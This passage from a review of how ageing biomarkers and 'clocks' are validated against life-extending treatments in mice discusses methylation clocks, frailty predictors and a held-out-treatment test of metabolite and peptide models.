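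| Treatment | Dose | Gain in males | Gain in females |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rapamycin | 14.7 parts per million | 23% | 26% |
| Acarbose | 1,000 parts per million | 22% | 5% |
| 17α-estradiol | 14 parts per million | 12% | 0% |
| Canagliflozin | 180 parts per million | 14% | 0% |
| Calorie restriction | 60% of normal food intake | 32% | 40% |

The table's figures for the drugs combine results from all three laboratories, while those for calorie restriction come from the Jackson Laboratory alone. For 17α-estradiol in males, Austad and colleagues give a gain of 19% at the best dose, whereas the table gives 12%, so an analyst who used the table would expect a response more than a third smaller. Badenoch and colleagues had to take the lifespan gains from other studies because they killed their own mice at 11 to 12 months to collect blood. Using gains from another study is legitimate only when the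 sex, dose and starting age match those of that study closely enough.

### Null and harmful interventions

A null intervention is one known to leave the latent property unchanged, and researchers use it to catch false responses. Suppose a clock's reading falls in response to every drug that reduces appetite, whether or not the drug affects ageing. The clock would pass a test with calorie restriction and perhaps with several drugs. Only a treatment that reduced appetite without lengthening life would reveal the fault. The most useful null interventions are therefore biologically active. Giving mice plain water would show whether the readings drift on their own, but not whether they also fall with metabolic changes that don't slow ageing.

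The table contains two such treatments, 17α-estradiol and canagliflozin. A good clock should show slower ageing in treated males, where the drugs are positive tests, and no change in treated females, where they are null tests. An equal fall in predicted age in both sexes would suggest that the clock was detecting exposure to the drug. One set of predictors based on blood metabolites did forecast longer lives for females on both drugs. Acarbose allows a graded comparison, since a clock that tracks lifespan should respond to it more strongly in males.

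Showing that a treatment has no effect is harder than showing that it has one. An experiment with 80% power to detect a 10% effect has a margin of error of about plus or minus 7 percentage points, by the usual normal approximation. It would detect a true gain of 5% less than 30% of the time. A result of 0% therefore rules out large effects but not small ones, and a clock that shows a slight benefit may be right.

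A drug may also leave lifespan unchanged because a benefit and a harm cancel out. Among old mice given canagliflozin, females have about three times as much of the drug in their blood as males. Austad and colleagues suggest that these levels may be toxic and may hide a benefit. If so, a clock that gave treated females a lower biological age would be right about ageing and wrong only about lifespan. A hidden benefit is less likely, however, because canagliflozin reduced age-related damage to the heart, blood vessels, liver, kidneys and adrenal glands in males but not in females. Fisetin, which some researchers expected to clear worn-out cells, had no effect on lifespan in either sex and did not clear such cells from any of the three tissues examined. It is a simpler null test but perhaps an easier one to pass, since a drug that does little at the dose given is unlikely to change a clock's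 reading.

Interventions that shorten life or speed up decline can be used to test whether a proxy can move in the unfavourable direction. A clock that fell after any disturbance of the blood would pass every test with a beneficial intervention, but it would wrongly rate a drug that killed mice early as beneficial. Canagliflozin started at 16 months in female mice could be used for this test, as could 16-hydroxyestradiol, which lengthens life in males but is toxic to females.

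Researchers disagree about the value of testing a measure of ageing on animals or people thought to be ageing faster. Moqri, Herzog and colleagues (2023), in *Biomarkers of Aging for the Identification and Evaluation of Longevity Interventions*, expect a good measure to respond to both faster and slower ageing, and to rise with chronic stress or poverty. Austad and colleagues regard supposed models of accelerated ageing as irrelevant to their own indicators, which they define only by the difference between normal and slow-ageing mice. A poison can kill an animal without making it age faster, so a clock whose age estimate did not change when mice received a lethal drug might be measuring ageing correctly, although one whose estimate fell would be suspect as a guide to survival.

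### Whether a longer life means slower ageing

The same difficulty arises with treatments that lengthen life. About 80% of UM-HET3 mice die of cancer. A drug that only held back tumours could therefore lengthen their lives considerably, and a clock that correctly showed no change in ageing would fail the test.

*Deep phenotyping and lifetime trajectories reveal limited effects of longevity regulators* (Xie, Fuchs and colleagues, 2022) argues that a treatment slows ageing only if it reduces the change between youth and old age. It distinguishes a rate effect, which slows that change, from a baseline effect, which shifts a trait by a similar amount at every age. Suppose a strength score falls from 100 in young mice to 60 in old ones, and two treatments each raise the old mice's score to 70. If the first treatment leaves young mice at 100, it has a rate effect, because the decline shrinks from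 40 points to 30. If the second also raises young mice to 110, the decline is still 40 points, so it has only a baseline effect.

| | Young mice | Old mice | Loss with age |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untreated | 100 | 60 | 40 |
| Treatment with a baseline effect | 110 | 70 | 40 |
| Treatment with a rate effect | 100 | 70 | 30 |

Researchers who studied only old mice could not tell these treatments apart. Xie and colleagues compare the baseline effect to caffeine's effect on memory. If caffeine improved memory as much in healthy young adults as in people with Alzheimer's disease, nobody would conclude that it slows the disease.

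The team therefore gave young mice the treatments as well. They first measured 222 traits, including heart rhythm, immune cells, hearing and exploratory behaviour, in untreated male mice of one inbred strain at six ages from 3 to 26 months. About 59% of the traits changed with age, but only about 5% of those had changed detectably by 5 months. Mice between 3 and 5 months old could therefore show what a treatment does before most age-related change begins. The team compared them with mice about 20 months old under three conditions that earlier studies had linked to longer life: a mutation that impairs growth hormone signalling, a mutation that cuts mTOR to a quarter of its normal level, and feeding every other day.

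| Share of age-sensitive traits | Growth hormone mutation | Reduced mTOR | Feeding every other day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Countered, with a larger effect in old mice | 5.2% | 9.4% | 10.8% |
| Countered, with no larger effect in old mice | 34.4% | 38.5% | 30.4% |
| Not affected | 36.5% | 35.9% | 47.1% |
| Shifted further in the direction of ageing | 18.8% | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Impossible to assess | 5.2% | 3.4% | 1.0% |

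Only the top row is consistent with slower ageing. Far more often, a treatment that made old mice look younger also changed young mice by a similar amount. For example, mice respond more slowly to a hot plate as they age. The growth hormone mutation made old mice respond faster, but it had much the same effect in mice too young to have slowed. Some of the larger effects in old mice in the top row may also reflect longer treatment, because the old mice had fasted for 19 months before testing and the young ones for only four weeks.

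The division between the first two rows depends on statistical significance, so the study may have missed some modest rate effects. But a different test, of whether the treatment's effect varied with age, still found a possible rate effect in only 10% to 16% of traits. Across the traits that each treatment countered, the effects in young and old mice were also correlated, at 0.83 for the growth hormone mutation, 0.69 for reduced mTOR and 0.60 for fasting.

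Xie and colleagues also cite an analysis of survival curves. In adult animals, the risk of death rises roughly exponentially with age, a pattern called the Gompertz law:

m(t) = A·e^(G·t)

Here m(t) is the risk of death at age t, A sets its starting level and G sets how fast it climbs. The analysis found that life-extending treatments in mice changed A but not G. If the risk doubles every three months, halving A delays every level of risk by three months, so the mice live longer even though their risk still doubles at the same rate.

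The main evidence that rapamycin does more than prevent fatal cancers comes from tissue pathology. Austad and colleagues point to an examination of mice killed at 22 months, an age that more than 80% of them normally reach. Ten kinds of tissue change had become significantly more common by that age. Rapamycin made nine less common, significantly so for five, which were in the liver, adrenal glands, endometrium, heart and tendons. If the drug had no effect and the ten changes were independent, at least nine would fall by chance only about 1% of the time. The changes are probably not fully independent, because they occurred in the same animals, but a drug that only prevented fatal cancers would not be expected to protect tendons.

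The pathology study dates from 2012, ten years before the work of Xie and colleagues, and does not directly answer their objection. It had no comparison group of young treated mice, though such a group would reveal little about damage that young mice rarely have. Xie and colleagues also argue that fewer lesions do not prove slower ageing. A drug that stops cells from dividing would suppress tumours even if mutations kept accumulating at the normal rate, and the animals' risk would return once treatment stopped. That argument is plausible for tumours, which doctors have used rapamycin to treat, but less convincing for a drug that reduces several unrelated kinds of damage in different organs.

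Experiments that vary the timing of treatment have mixed results. Brief exposure to rapamycin early in life can lengthen survival in mice even if they never receive it again, as expected if the drug causes a lasting change. But starting rapamycin in late middle age gives almost the full benefit, which is hard to explain if the drug works by slowing damage that builds up evenly throughout adult life. The results of Xie and colleagues may not apply to rapamycin, because they did not test the drug and their mTOR mutants had low levels of the protein throughout development, whereas most rapamycin studies treat adults. They also studied only males of one strain, and compared different animals at each age instead of following the same ones.

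The dispute does not cast doubt on the effects on lifespan, but it changes what those effects can be used to test. A lasting baseline effect could correctly lower the reading of a clock that estimates biological age, since the animal would resemble a younger one and might share its lower risk of death. A pace-of-ageing clock should not respond to the same treatment, because the animal would still be deteriorating at the normal speed. One treatment could therefore be a positive test for the first type of clock and a null test for the second. Researchers can distinguish a baseline effect from a change in the pace of ageing by including a group of young treated mice and checking whether the clock's response grows with age or appears in full within weeks.

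### Why humans are the difficult case

No treatment is known to slow ageing in humans, and a trial that could prove such an effect would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. Experiments in other primates suggest that even a long trial might not give a clear answer. Two studies of calorie restriction in rhesus monkeys, which ran between 1987 and 2017, reached different conclusions. Restricted monkeys lived longer in the study where the control animals were heavier, but not in the one where the controls were leaner. Calorie restriction has a large and well-established effect on lifespan in mice, but it is uncertain whether it has any effect in monkeys, which are much closer relatives of humans.

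Researchers have looked for an outcome that is cheaper to measure than death. The proposed Targeting Aging with Metformin trial would measure how long people remain free of any of several common diseases of old age. Its advocates have agreed this endpoint with the US Food and Drug Administration, but the trial would cost about $50 million, which nobody has yet provided. An ongoing trial of rapamycin in pet dogs uses lifespan as its main outcome, with 80% power to detect a 9% change. A clear result would give researchers a known effect in animals that share human homes and receive advanced medical care, though not in humans.

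Moqri and colleagues wrote their paper as the Biomarkers of Aging Consortium, a group of researchers who want common standards for measures of ageing. They propose judging a measure by whether it is practical and affordable, predicts death and loss of function better than chronological age, reflects the underlying biology, works across tissues, populations and species, and responds to treatments that change ageing. They do not regard meeting all these criteria as necessary or sufficient for validation.

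The last criterion seems circular, since researchers need protective treatments to test the measures and measures to find the treatments. The Consortium proposes starting with treatments whose benefits researchers have shown directly. Researchers would use those treatments to compare and improve the measures, then use the measures that performed well to screen new candidate treatments. But the Consortium's own definition of a geroprotector slightly undermines this plan, because it requires a treatment to improve tested biomarkers of ageing as well as health or lifespan. If researchers used that definition to choose treatments for a validation test, they would exclude any effective drug that the biomarkers had missed, and the biomarkers would look more sensitive than they are. Researchers should therefore choose the treatments based only on their effects on health and survival.

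The plan already works in mice, where several treatments reliably lengthen life. For humans, Moqri and colleagues name calorie restriction, exercise, mTOR inhibitors and blood plasma replacement as candidates with enough evidence to justify trials, which is a much lower standard than a known effect. They consider total mortality impractical as the main outcome of a human trial and discuss alternatives such as disability-free survival. They recommend storing samples so that clocks invented after a trial begins can be tested against its eventual health results.

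## Clocks trained on age, tested with life-extending treatments in mice

In the simplest version of the test, researchers fit a clock to the chronological ages of untreated mice, then apply it to mice given a life-extending treatment and to untreated mice of the same age. If the clock predicts lower ages for the treated mice, it does so without having been trained to respond to the treatment. Several groups ran this test in 2017 and 2018, using calorie restriction, rapamycin and mutations that make mice small and long-lived.

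### A liver clock and a blood clock

Wang, Tsui and colleagues (2017), in *Epigenetic aging signatures in mice livers are slowed by dwarfism, calorie restriction and rapamycin treatment*, fitted an elastic net to liver samples from 107 mice aged up to 26 months. The resulting clock uses 148 CpG sites. In untreated mice aged 22 months, its estimates were wrong by 4.2 months on average.

The team then applied the clock to long-lived mice, four in each group. The dwarf mice were males with a mutation that leaves them short of growth hormone. The others were UM-HET3 females that had either eaten 60% of the normal amount of food or received rapamycin from the age of 4 months. The last column below shows how far the estimates should have fallen if each treatment slowed ageing evenly. The calculation uses assumed lifespan increases of 50% for the dwarf mutation (the upper figure Wang and colleagues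 give), 40% for calorie restriction and 26% for rapamycin.

| Group | Age | Fall in estimated age | Fall expected from even slowing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dwarf mutation | 22 months | 10.1 months | 7.3 months |
| Calorie restriction | 22 months | 9.4 months | 6.3 months at most |
| Rapamycin | 22 months | 6.0 months | 3.7 months |
| Dwarf mutation | 2 months | 1.5 months | 0.7 months |

All four reductions in predicted age were statistically significant, and at 22 months larger reductions went with larger gains in lifespan. The reductions are larger than a uniform slowing of aging would produce, but four mice per group are too few to estimate the size of an effect to within two or three months.

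At two months, when mice have hardly begun to age, the clock already estimated dwarf mice to be 1.5 months younger than normal mice. Wang and colleagues attribute this to delayed development. Some of the gap at 22 months may therefore be a baseline effect that dates from youth. The team had no young mice on calorie restriction or rapamycin, so it could not check those treatments for a similar effect.

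The team also did not keep the treated mice completely separate when building the clock. Before fitting it, they used a statistical procedure to remove differences between laboratories, strains and sequencing methods. They gave the procedure each mouse's age, sex and treatment so it would preserve differences linked to them. The treated mice did not influence the clock's weights, but their treatment labels helped shape the data that went into it, which may have sharpened the contrast with the controls. One untreated mouse from each control group also went into the training data, leaving at most three per group for the comparison.

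In *Using DNA methylation profiling to evaluate biological age and longevity interventions*, Petkovich, Podolskiy and colleagues (2017) built a clock from the blood of 141 untreated male mice of one inbred strain. It uses methylation at 90 of about 1.9 million sites. For males of the same strain on calorie restriction since 14 weeks of age, the clock estimated an age 20% below their chronological age on average.

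That comparison has a weakness, because the clock was trained on all the untreated mice of this strain and so estimated their ages to within about 16 days. Penalised regression tends to pull estimates for new animals towards the average age of the training sample, so it may underestimate the ages of old mice outside the training data, whatever their diet. But the team also tested a second strain, with no mice in the training data, and the clock again estimated the restricted mice to be 20% younger than the controls. If calorie restriction slowed ageing evenly, a reduction of that size would correspond to living 25% longer, which is a plausible gain.

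The response to calorie restriction was smaller in 10-month-old mice than in older ones, as expected if restriction gradually slows ageing. Two months of restriction from the age of 4 months had no detectable effect. This is evidence against a large, immediate response to eating less, but it provides little evidence about slow changes. Gradual slowing would have lowered the age estimates by only about half a month in that time, and the clock's error in young mice is one to three months.

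The blood clock also gave lower ages for Snell dwarf mice and for dwarf mice without the growth hormone receptor. It put Snell dwarfs at about 50% younger than their controls. Petkovich and colleagues call this consistent with the dwarfs' 42% longer average survival, but if the dwarfs aged at a constant slower rate that matched their survival, they would appear only about 30% younger. All these dwarfs were about six months old, so delayed development could explain much of the difference.

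### The conflict over rapamycin

Petkovich and colleagues did not test rapamycin. Thompson, Chwiałkowska and colleagues tested it in *A multi-tissue full lifespan epigenetic clock for mice* (2018) and did not find the effect that Wang and colleagues had reported. Thompson and colleagues pooled 1,189 samples from several tissues, many from earlier studies, and excluded all the mice in the longevity experiments, including the controls, from the training data.

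The team built clocks from the rest in two ways. Elastic net regression kept 582 of 193,651 sites. Ridge regression kept every site, because it penalises only the squares of the weights (α = 0 in the elastic net formula). They also built both kinds of clock from 952 sites in stretches of DNA that mammals share.

All of the clocks gave younger ages for calorie-restricted mice, though they differed in sensitivity. None showed a significant effect of rapamycin. Thompson and colleagues suggest that one reason is the small number of mice, with only four on rapamycin and four controls.

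Thompson and colleagues used the same UM-HET3 livers as Wang and colleagues, so differences in tissue, dose, length of treatment or mice cannot explain their conflicting results. The choice between ridge regression and the elastic net cannot explain them either, because Wang and colleagues found the effect with an elastic net, while Thompson and colleagues missed it with both methods.

We can't tell from the published results which of the remaining differences mattered, because they all changed at once. Wang and colleagues trained their clock only on liver, while Thompson and colleagues used many tissues. The rapamycin data came from whole-genome sequencing. Wang and colleagues had some data of that kind in their training set, but Thompson and colleagues trained only on data from a method that concentrates on regions rich in CpG sites. The two teams also used different significance tests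 and prepared the data differently, and only Wang and colleagues supplied the treatment labels during preparation.

Thompson and colleagues also suspect that the quality of the sequencing was a problem. Wang and colleagues had sequenced the UM-HET3 livers to an expected depth of five reads per site, compared with fifteen for the dwarf mice. With five reads, the measured methylation of a site can only be 0%, 20%, 40% and so on, which adds a lot of noise. The ridge clock did respond to the dwarf livers, but the dwarf mutation also has a larger effect on lifespan, so its effect on the clock may have been easier to detect at any depth.

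The conflict is also smaller than it looks. In the same strain, even calorie restriction missed statistical significance with the ridge clock (p = 0.083, against 0.15 for rapamycin). Four treated and four untreated mice make 16 possible treated-untreated pairs, and these p-values correspond to the treated mouse having the lower estimated age in 14 pairs for calorie restriction and 13 for rapamycin. In an experiment this small, whether a clock "detects" a treatment can depend on one or two mice. If estimates for individual mice scatter by about 4 months, an experiment would need roughly 20 mice per group to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of 3.7 months.

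Johnson and colleagues mention another negative result, in which rapamycin did not significantly lower epigenetic age in marmosets. But that study used blood instead of liver and also differed in species, dose, duration and clocks, so it cannot establish what happened in the mice.

### Accuracy on age and sensitivity to treatment

The difference between the methods was easier to see in the dwarf mice, where only the ridge regression clock clearly showed younger ages in all three strains. Yet the elastic net clock was more accurate when Thompson and colleagues tested each clock on batches of samples left out of the fitting, with a typical error of 2.5 months against 3.1 for ridge regression. They concluded that, because of this trade-off, a clock built to estimate age as accurately as possible may be a poor choice for detecting the effects of treatments.

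The biomarker paradox predicts something like this, because a closer fit to chronological age can remove the differences between animals of the same age. Thompson and colleagues offer a different explanation. Their mice came from many strains, and genetic differences affect methylation, so a mouse's strain may more easily disturb a clock with few sites. Their results don't distinguish between these explanations, because the ridge clock was less accurate and also used more than 300 times as many sites.

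The ridge clock also gave the youngest ages to mice that ate a low-fat diet and whose mothers had eaten one, but the elastic net clocks did not. Nobody had established that this combination of diets lengthens life, so the ridge clock may have detected a real benefit or responded to something irrelevant. An intervention known to have no effect on lifespan could have shown whether the clock is too sensitive, but none of these studies of methylation clocks included one.

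Meer, Podolskiy and colleagues (2018), in *A whole lifespan mouse multi-tissue DNA methylation clock*, reached the opposite conclusion about accuracy. They compared the liver clock, the blood clock, their own new 435-site clock, and the "young-mouse clock" from *Multi-tissue DNA methylation age predictor in mouse*, which was developed using only mice up to 41 weeks old. In blood from untreated mice that were not used to train any of these clocks, the average errors were 2.1 months for the blood clock, 3.8 for the new clock, 6.7 for the young-mouse clock and 10.3 for the liver clock.

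In blood samples, only the blood clock, which was the most accurate, responded significantly to calorie restriction in both strains and to both dwarf mutations. The new clock shifted in the right direction in all four cases, but the shift was significant only in mice without the growth hormone receptor. The other two clocks showed no significant effects. Meer and colleagues therefore argue that clocks that perform better on untreated animals are better at detecting the effects of treatments.

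The blood clock had other advantages in this comparison besides its accuracy. Its developers had trained it on blood, and the test samples came from their own earlier study. In the livers of another dwarf strain, only the liver clock responded. It had an advantage there, because the whole-genome sequencing used on those samples covered fewer than 90% of the sites that the other clocks needed. Thompson and colleagues made a fairer comparison by fitting both kinds of clock to the same samples.

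The two conclusions are partly compatible. An average error of ten months can easily hide a treatment effect of three or four months, so a very inaccurate clock will miss the effects of most treatments. But when two clocks' average errors are within a month of each other, their sensitivity may depend more on which sites they use. The training data hardly determine which sites a clock uses. When Petkovich and colleagues split their 141 mice in half and fitted a clock to each half, the clocks used 61 and 77 sites and had only 18 in common, yet both estimated age well. Two such clocks could respond differently to a drug that affects only some of those sites.

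Average error can mislead even as a measure of accuracy. In a separate set of 31 samples, Meer and colleagues found average errors of 53 days for their own clock, 54 for the liver clock and 58 for the young-mouse clock. But the liver and young-mouse estimates rose by only about 0.15 days for each extra day of age. Both clocks gave nearly the same reading for every mouse, and their errors were small only because that reading was close to the mice's ages.

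### FRIGHT and AFRAID

Methylation studies usually kill the mouse or take a single sample, so they rarely show whether a mouse whose predicted age is below its real age lives longer. Schultz, Kane and colleagues (2020) could check this in *Age and life expectancy clocks based on machine learning analysis of mouse frailty* because they followed 60 male mice from the age of 21 months until death. About every six weeks, one researcher checked each mouse for 29 signs of frailty, such as tremor, a stiff tail, hearing loss and a curved spine, and scored each sign 0 if absent, 0.5 if mild and 1 if severe. The team also recorded changes in weight.

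Two predictors were trained on half of the mice and tested on the other half. FRIGHT estimates a mouse's chronological age, while AFRAID estimates how long it has left to live and uses chronological age as one of its inputs. Both are random forests, which average the results of many decision trees. Each tree sorts the mice by thresholds, for example by whether a mouse has lost more than a certain amount of weight.

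FRIGHT estimated age with a median error of 1.3 months. But among mice of the same age, the gap between FRIGHT age and true age was only weakly related to survival, except at a few ages, mainly the oldest. The team also estimated age from the plain frailty score, which weights every sign equally. These estimates were less accurate, with a median error of 1.8 months, but their errors were more closely related to survival than FRIGHT's at 10 of the 11 ages tested. Each age had only 5 to 26 mice, so no single comparison is strong evidence, but the pattern fits the biomarker paradox.

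AFRAID predicted remaining life with a median error of 1.7 months. It also predicted differences in survival among mice of the same age better than FRIGHT did. At 24 months, for example, its predictions explained 45% of the variation in survival, compared with 30% for FRIGHT's age gap.

Schultz and colleagues then applied both predictors to mice given one of two treatments. Enalapril, a blood-pressure drug, improves health in mice but does not extend their maximum lifespan. Methionine restriction, a diet low in one amino acid, improves health and lengthens life. One group started enalapril at 16 months of age, and another started methionine restriction at 21 months.

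| | Enalapril, mice aged 23 months | Methionine restriction, mice aged 27 months |
|---|---|---|
| Mice, untreated and treated | 13 and 21 | 11 and 13 |
| FRIGHT age, untreated and treated | 27.8 and 26.8 months (p = 0.046) | 29.8 and 29.1 months (p = 0.039) |
| AFRAID remaining life, untreated and treated | 5.9 and 6.2 months (p = 0.29) | 3.0 and 4.3 months (p = 0.006) |

FRIGHT responded to both treatments and AFRAID only to the one that lengthens life, as expected if FRIGHT measures general condition and AFRAID measures survival, but the FRIGHT results are only just significant. AFRAID's result for enalapril is compatible with anything from a small loss to a gain of almost a month, so it does not show that the drug has no effect on AFRAID's predictions. FRIGHT also estimated the age of 23-month-old mice at about 27 or 28 months, so only the difference between the groups is informative.

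The 1.3-month gain that AFRAID predicted for methionine restriction agrees in direction with earlier lifespan studies, but the team did not follow the mice in either experiment until death, so nobody checked the prediction in the same animals. The diet could also have shifted the prediction by changing the mice's weight directly, without any change in ageing. One of AFRAID's most important inputs was total weight change since the age of 21 months, which is when the diet began.

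### Two readings of a missed response

When a clock does not respond to a treatment that lengthens life, and the experiment was large enough to detect a response, the clock may be faulty, or the treatment may lengthen life by a route the clock does not cover. In the second case, the clock may still be a good measure of something narrower. Fight Aging!'s *The Latest Data on Epigenetic Clocks Suggests that they are Not Yet Ready*, a commentary on the findings of Thompson and colleagues, argues that a clock may reflect only some of the causes of ageing, or the failure of only some organs.

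Rapamycin could be such a case, if it lengthens life mainly by holding back tumours elsewhere in the body and leaves methylation in healthy liver unchanged. Wang and colleagues note that the drug also speeds up cataracts and testicular degeneration while delaying signs of ageing in other tissues. A clock built from lens tissue might therefore correctly show faster ageing in a mouse that would live longer.

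Applying a second clock to the same samples can help to choose between the explanations. The ridge clock responded to the dwarf mice where the elastic net clocks did not, so the mutations had changed methylation in those samples. But if the ridge clock was responding to small size or slow development, the elastic net clocks' lack of response may have been correct. To find out, researchers would need to compare the clocks in young and old dwarf mice and follow the animals until they died.

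The second explanation is easy to abuse, because researchers could excuse any failure by deciding after the experiment that the treatment worked by some other route. They need to state beforehand what the clock covers, for instance ageing of the liver but not the risk of cancer, and choose treatments that act on that kind of ageing. Whether a clock is faulty or merely narrow matters less to someone screening drugs for longer life. If the clock does not respond to rapamycin, they would reject one of the most reliable life-extending drugs known in mice in either case.

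## Training on some interventions and testing on another

A clock fitted to chronological age may miss a life-extending treatment because its training data contain no treated animals. Researchers can instead train a predictor on both treated and untreated animals, with each treatment's known effect on lifespan as the target. But a predictor that fits these data well may only be relying on effects specific to those treatments. To find out whether it would work on a new drug, researchers have to leave at least one treatment out of training and test the predictor on it.

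### What researchers can hold out

Researchers usually test a predictor with tenfold cross-validation. They divide the animals at random into ten parts, train on nine, test on the tenth, and repeat until every part has been the test set. This measures how well the predictor works on more animals of the same kind, but not how well it would work on a new drug, because the training data still include most of the animals that received the same drug as a tested animal.

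Suppose that 12 mice receive each of five drugs, and that each drug leaves its own trace in the blood, such as a breakdown product found in no other mice. If researchers hold out a tenth of the mice for testing, about 11 of the 12 on each drug remain in the training set. A predictor could link the first drug's trace to a 23% gain in lifespan, the second's to a 12% gain, and so on. It would then estimate the gains of the held-out mice almost perfectly without using any information about ageing. A sixth drug would leave none of the five traces, so the predictor would have no basis for estimating its effect.

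Holding out larger units removes some of these shortcuts but leaves others.

| Held out | What could still produce a false success |
|---|---|
| Individual animals | Traces of each treatment, laboratory or batch |
| A laboratory or study | Traces of the same treatment in other studies |
| A sex or strain | Traces of the same treatment in the other sex or in other strains |
| A single treatment | Traces of similar treatments, or of being treated at all |
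| A class of treatments, such as all mutations | Side effects that very different treatments have in common |

A predictor can look much less accurate when whole data sets are held out for testing instead of random samples. In 2024, Tyshkovskiy, Kholdina and colleagues trained a predictor of mortality on gene activity in mice and rats from 96 studies (*Transcriptomic Hallmarks of Mortality Reveal Universal and Specific Mechanisms of Aging*). The correlation between its estimates and the expected values was 0.94 when they held out random samples, but 0.81 when they held out one whole data set at a time. By squared correlation, the predictor explained about 89% of the variation in the first test and about 66% in the second.

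### The novel intervention test

Badenoch and colleagues held out one treatment at a time, a procedure they call the novel intervention test. At 4 months of age, UM-HET3 mice started on rapamycin, acarbose, 17α-estradiol, canagliflozin or calorie restriction, while others remained untreated. The team killed the mice at 11 to 12 months and used mass spectrometry to measure metabolites (small molecules) and peptides (protein fragments) in their blood plasma. Mice of that age are young adults, so diseases of old age are unlikely to have affected the measurements much.

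The full data covered 12,320 metabolites and 17,628 peptides. The team also prepared smaller versions, limited to the 1,051 metabolites whose chemical structure they could identify and the 6,651 peptides with no missing values in the control mice. They analysed metabolites alone, peptides alone and the two together, which gave six data sets with 127 to 151 males in each.

The team set each mouse's target value to the published median gain in lifespan for its treatment in males, which ranged from 12% for 17α-estradiol to 32% for calorie restriction. Untreated mice got a target value of zero. Since all the mice on rapamycin have the same target value, the data can't show why one of them might outlive another.

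To predict the labels, the team used XGBoost, a version of boosted-tree regression. Like a random forest, the method combines many decision trees, and each tree gives the same estimate to all the mice that end up on the same branch. But boosting builds the trees one after another. It starts with one estimate for all mice, calculates how far each mouse's label lies from that estimate, and fits a tree to these errors. It then adds a fraction η of the tree's output to the estimates and repeats the procedure:

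new estimate = old estimate + η·(output of a tree fitted to the remaining errors)

Suppose a mouse given rapamycin has an estimate of 8% and a label of 23%, so the error is 15 points. If the next tree puts the mouse on a branch where the average error is 10 points, and η is 0.2, the estimate rises to 10%. Over hundreds of rounds, the estimates approach the labels. Because trees can combine thresholds, a metabolite may contribute to the estimate even if it rises with one treatment and falls with another.

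The team trained the model on the controls and four of the treatments, then applied it to the mice on the fifth. They ran the model 20 times, took the median estimate for each mouse, and compared the treated group with the controls using a t-test. They then repeated the procedure with each of the other treatments left out.

In males, all five left-out treatments scored significantly above the controls in all six data sets. If any of the five had been an untested drug, the procedure would have singled it out after eight months of treatment, whereas a lifespan study in mice takes at least three years.

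The team also applied the models to male mice with one of two mutations that lengthen life. All six models gave Snell dwarf mice higher estimates than their normal littermates, and five of the six did so for mice without the growth hormone receptor. These results are in some ways more convincing than those for the drugs. The training data included no mutants, so the test held out a whole class of intervention, and the mice belonged to other strains. They had also received no drug, so traces of one could not have raised their scores. However, growth hormone mutants are small, as are the calorie-restricted mice in the training data, so the models may have responded partly to reduced growth.

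### Failures in females

Females provide a harder test, because two of the five treatments do not lengthen their lives. Models trained on females failed to predict lifespan gains in either sex. Badenoch and colleagues suspect this is because only rapamycin and calorie restriction have large benefits in females. They therefore trained models on males, again leaving out the treatment being tested, and applied them to females.

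| Treatment | Published gain in females | Metabolite models | Peptide-only models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction | 40% | Longer life | Longer life |
| Rapamycin | 26% | No effect | No effect |
| Acarbose | 5% | Longer life | No effect |
| 17α-estradiol | 0% | Longer life | No effect |
| Canagliflozin | 0% | Longer life | No effect |

The models that used metabolites were right about only two of the five treatments. Predicting that every treatment was effective would have been right about three. The models' most serious error was to predict no benefit from rapamycin, the most effective single drug known in female mice. The paper is inconsistent about this, because its discussion section lists rapamycin among the treatments for which two of the metabolite models predicted longer life in females. If so, those two models would have predicted that all five treatments were effective,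 and would not have distinguished between them.

The peptide models did better, because they correctly showed no benefit from 17α-estradiol or canagliflozin. But they also failed to detect rapamycin's benefit, and a model that detected only calorie restriction would have given the same five answers. Calorie restriction may also be easy to detect for reasons unrelated to ageing. The restricted mice received their only meal of the day between 8 and 9 in the morning, while the other mice could eat at any time, and the team took all the blood samples between 8 and 11 in the morning.

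Badenoch and colleagues suggest that 17α-estradiol and canagliflozin may benefit females, but that harmful side effects hide the benefit. Austad and colleagues suspect the same of canagliflozin and report that researchers are testing the idea by giving females lower doses or treating them only when they are younger. If those females live longer, the explanation will become more credible. Until then, a simpler explanation is that the models detected metabolic effects that occur whether or not the drugs extend life.

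The models also predicted lifespan gains of 14% to 18% for untreated females, although untreated females in this stock outlive untreated males by only about 4% on average. The training data included no females, and these healthy, untreated animals scored as high as animals given an effective drug should. Comparing treated females with untreated ones corrects for this, but the result shows that a score well above zero may have nothing to do with slower ageing.

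### Whether the models recognise slower ageing or treatment

All the treated males in the training data had received something that lengthens male life, and no group had received a drug that affects metabolism without affecting lifespan. A model could therefore pass the novel intervention test by detecting any sign of treatment. Such a model would give each left-out group the average gain of the four treatments it was trained on. If the groups were equally large, its estimates would be as follows.

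| Left-out treatment | Published gain in males | Estimate from a model that recognises only treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Calorie restriction | 32% | 17.8% |
| Rapamycin | 23% | 20.0% |
| Acarbose | 22% | 20.3% |
| Canagliflozin | 14% | 22.3% |
| 17α-estradiol | 12% | 22.8% |

This model would score all five treatments far above the controls, although it contained no information about ageing. It would also rank them in reverse order of their gains, because leaving out a treatment with a large gain lowers the average of those that remain. Passing the test shows that a model can separate treated males from controls, which is much easier than estimating how well each treatment works. Boosted trees are also poor at predicting values outside the range of their training labels. With calorie restriction left out, the highest label is 23%, so the model is unlikely to predict the true figure of 32%.

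In a follow-up, *Multi-Tissue Metabolomic Signatures of Five Longevity Interventions Converge on Ergothioneine*, Badenoch, Fiehn and colleagues (2026) repeated the test in males, using metabolites from plasma, brain, liver, muscle, kidney and two kinds of fat. The models separated all five left-out treatments from controls in every tissue. In plasma, the estimated lifespan gains for individual mice on 17α-estradiol ranged from 12% to 26%. The published gain is 12%, so the models overestimated the drug's effect. A model that detected only whether a mouse had been treated would also overestimate it.

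Some of the metabolites that contributed most to the estimates in the 2025 study may also reflect treatment rather than ageing. The team ranked them with SHAP, a method that divides each estimate among the features that produced it. The sixteenth was a compound they identified as the antibiotic sulfamethoxazole, which they had not detected in any control mouse. Even if that identification is wrong, a substance that occurs only in treated mice would help a model recognise them without providing information about ageing. Eight of the top 20 were triglycerides, a class of fats that made up only 16% of the metabolites in the data. Acarbose slows the digestion of carbohydrates and restricted mice eat less, so the treatments may have altered fats in the blood directly.

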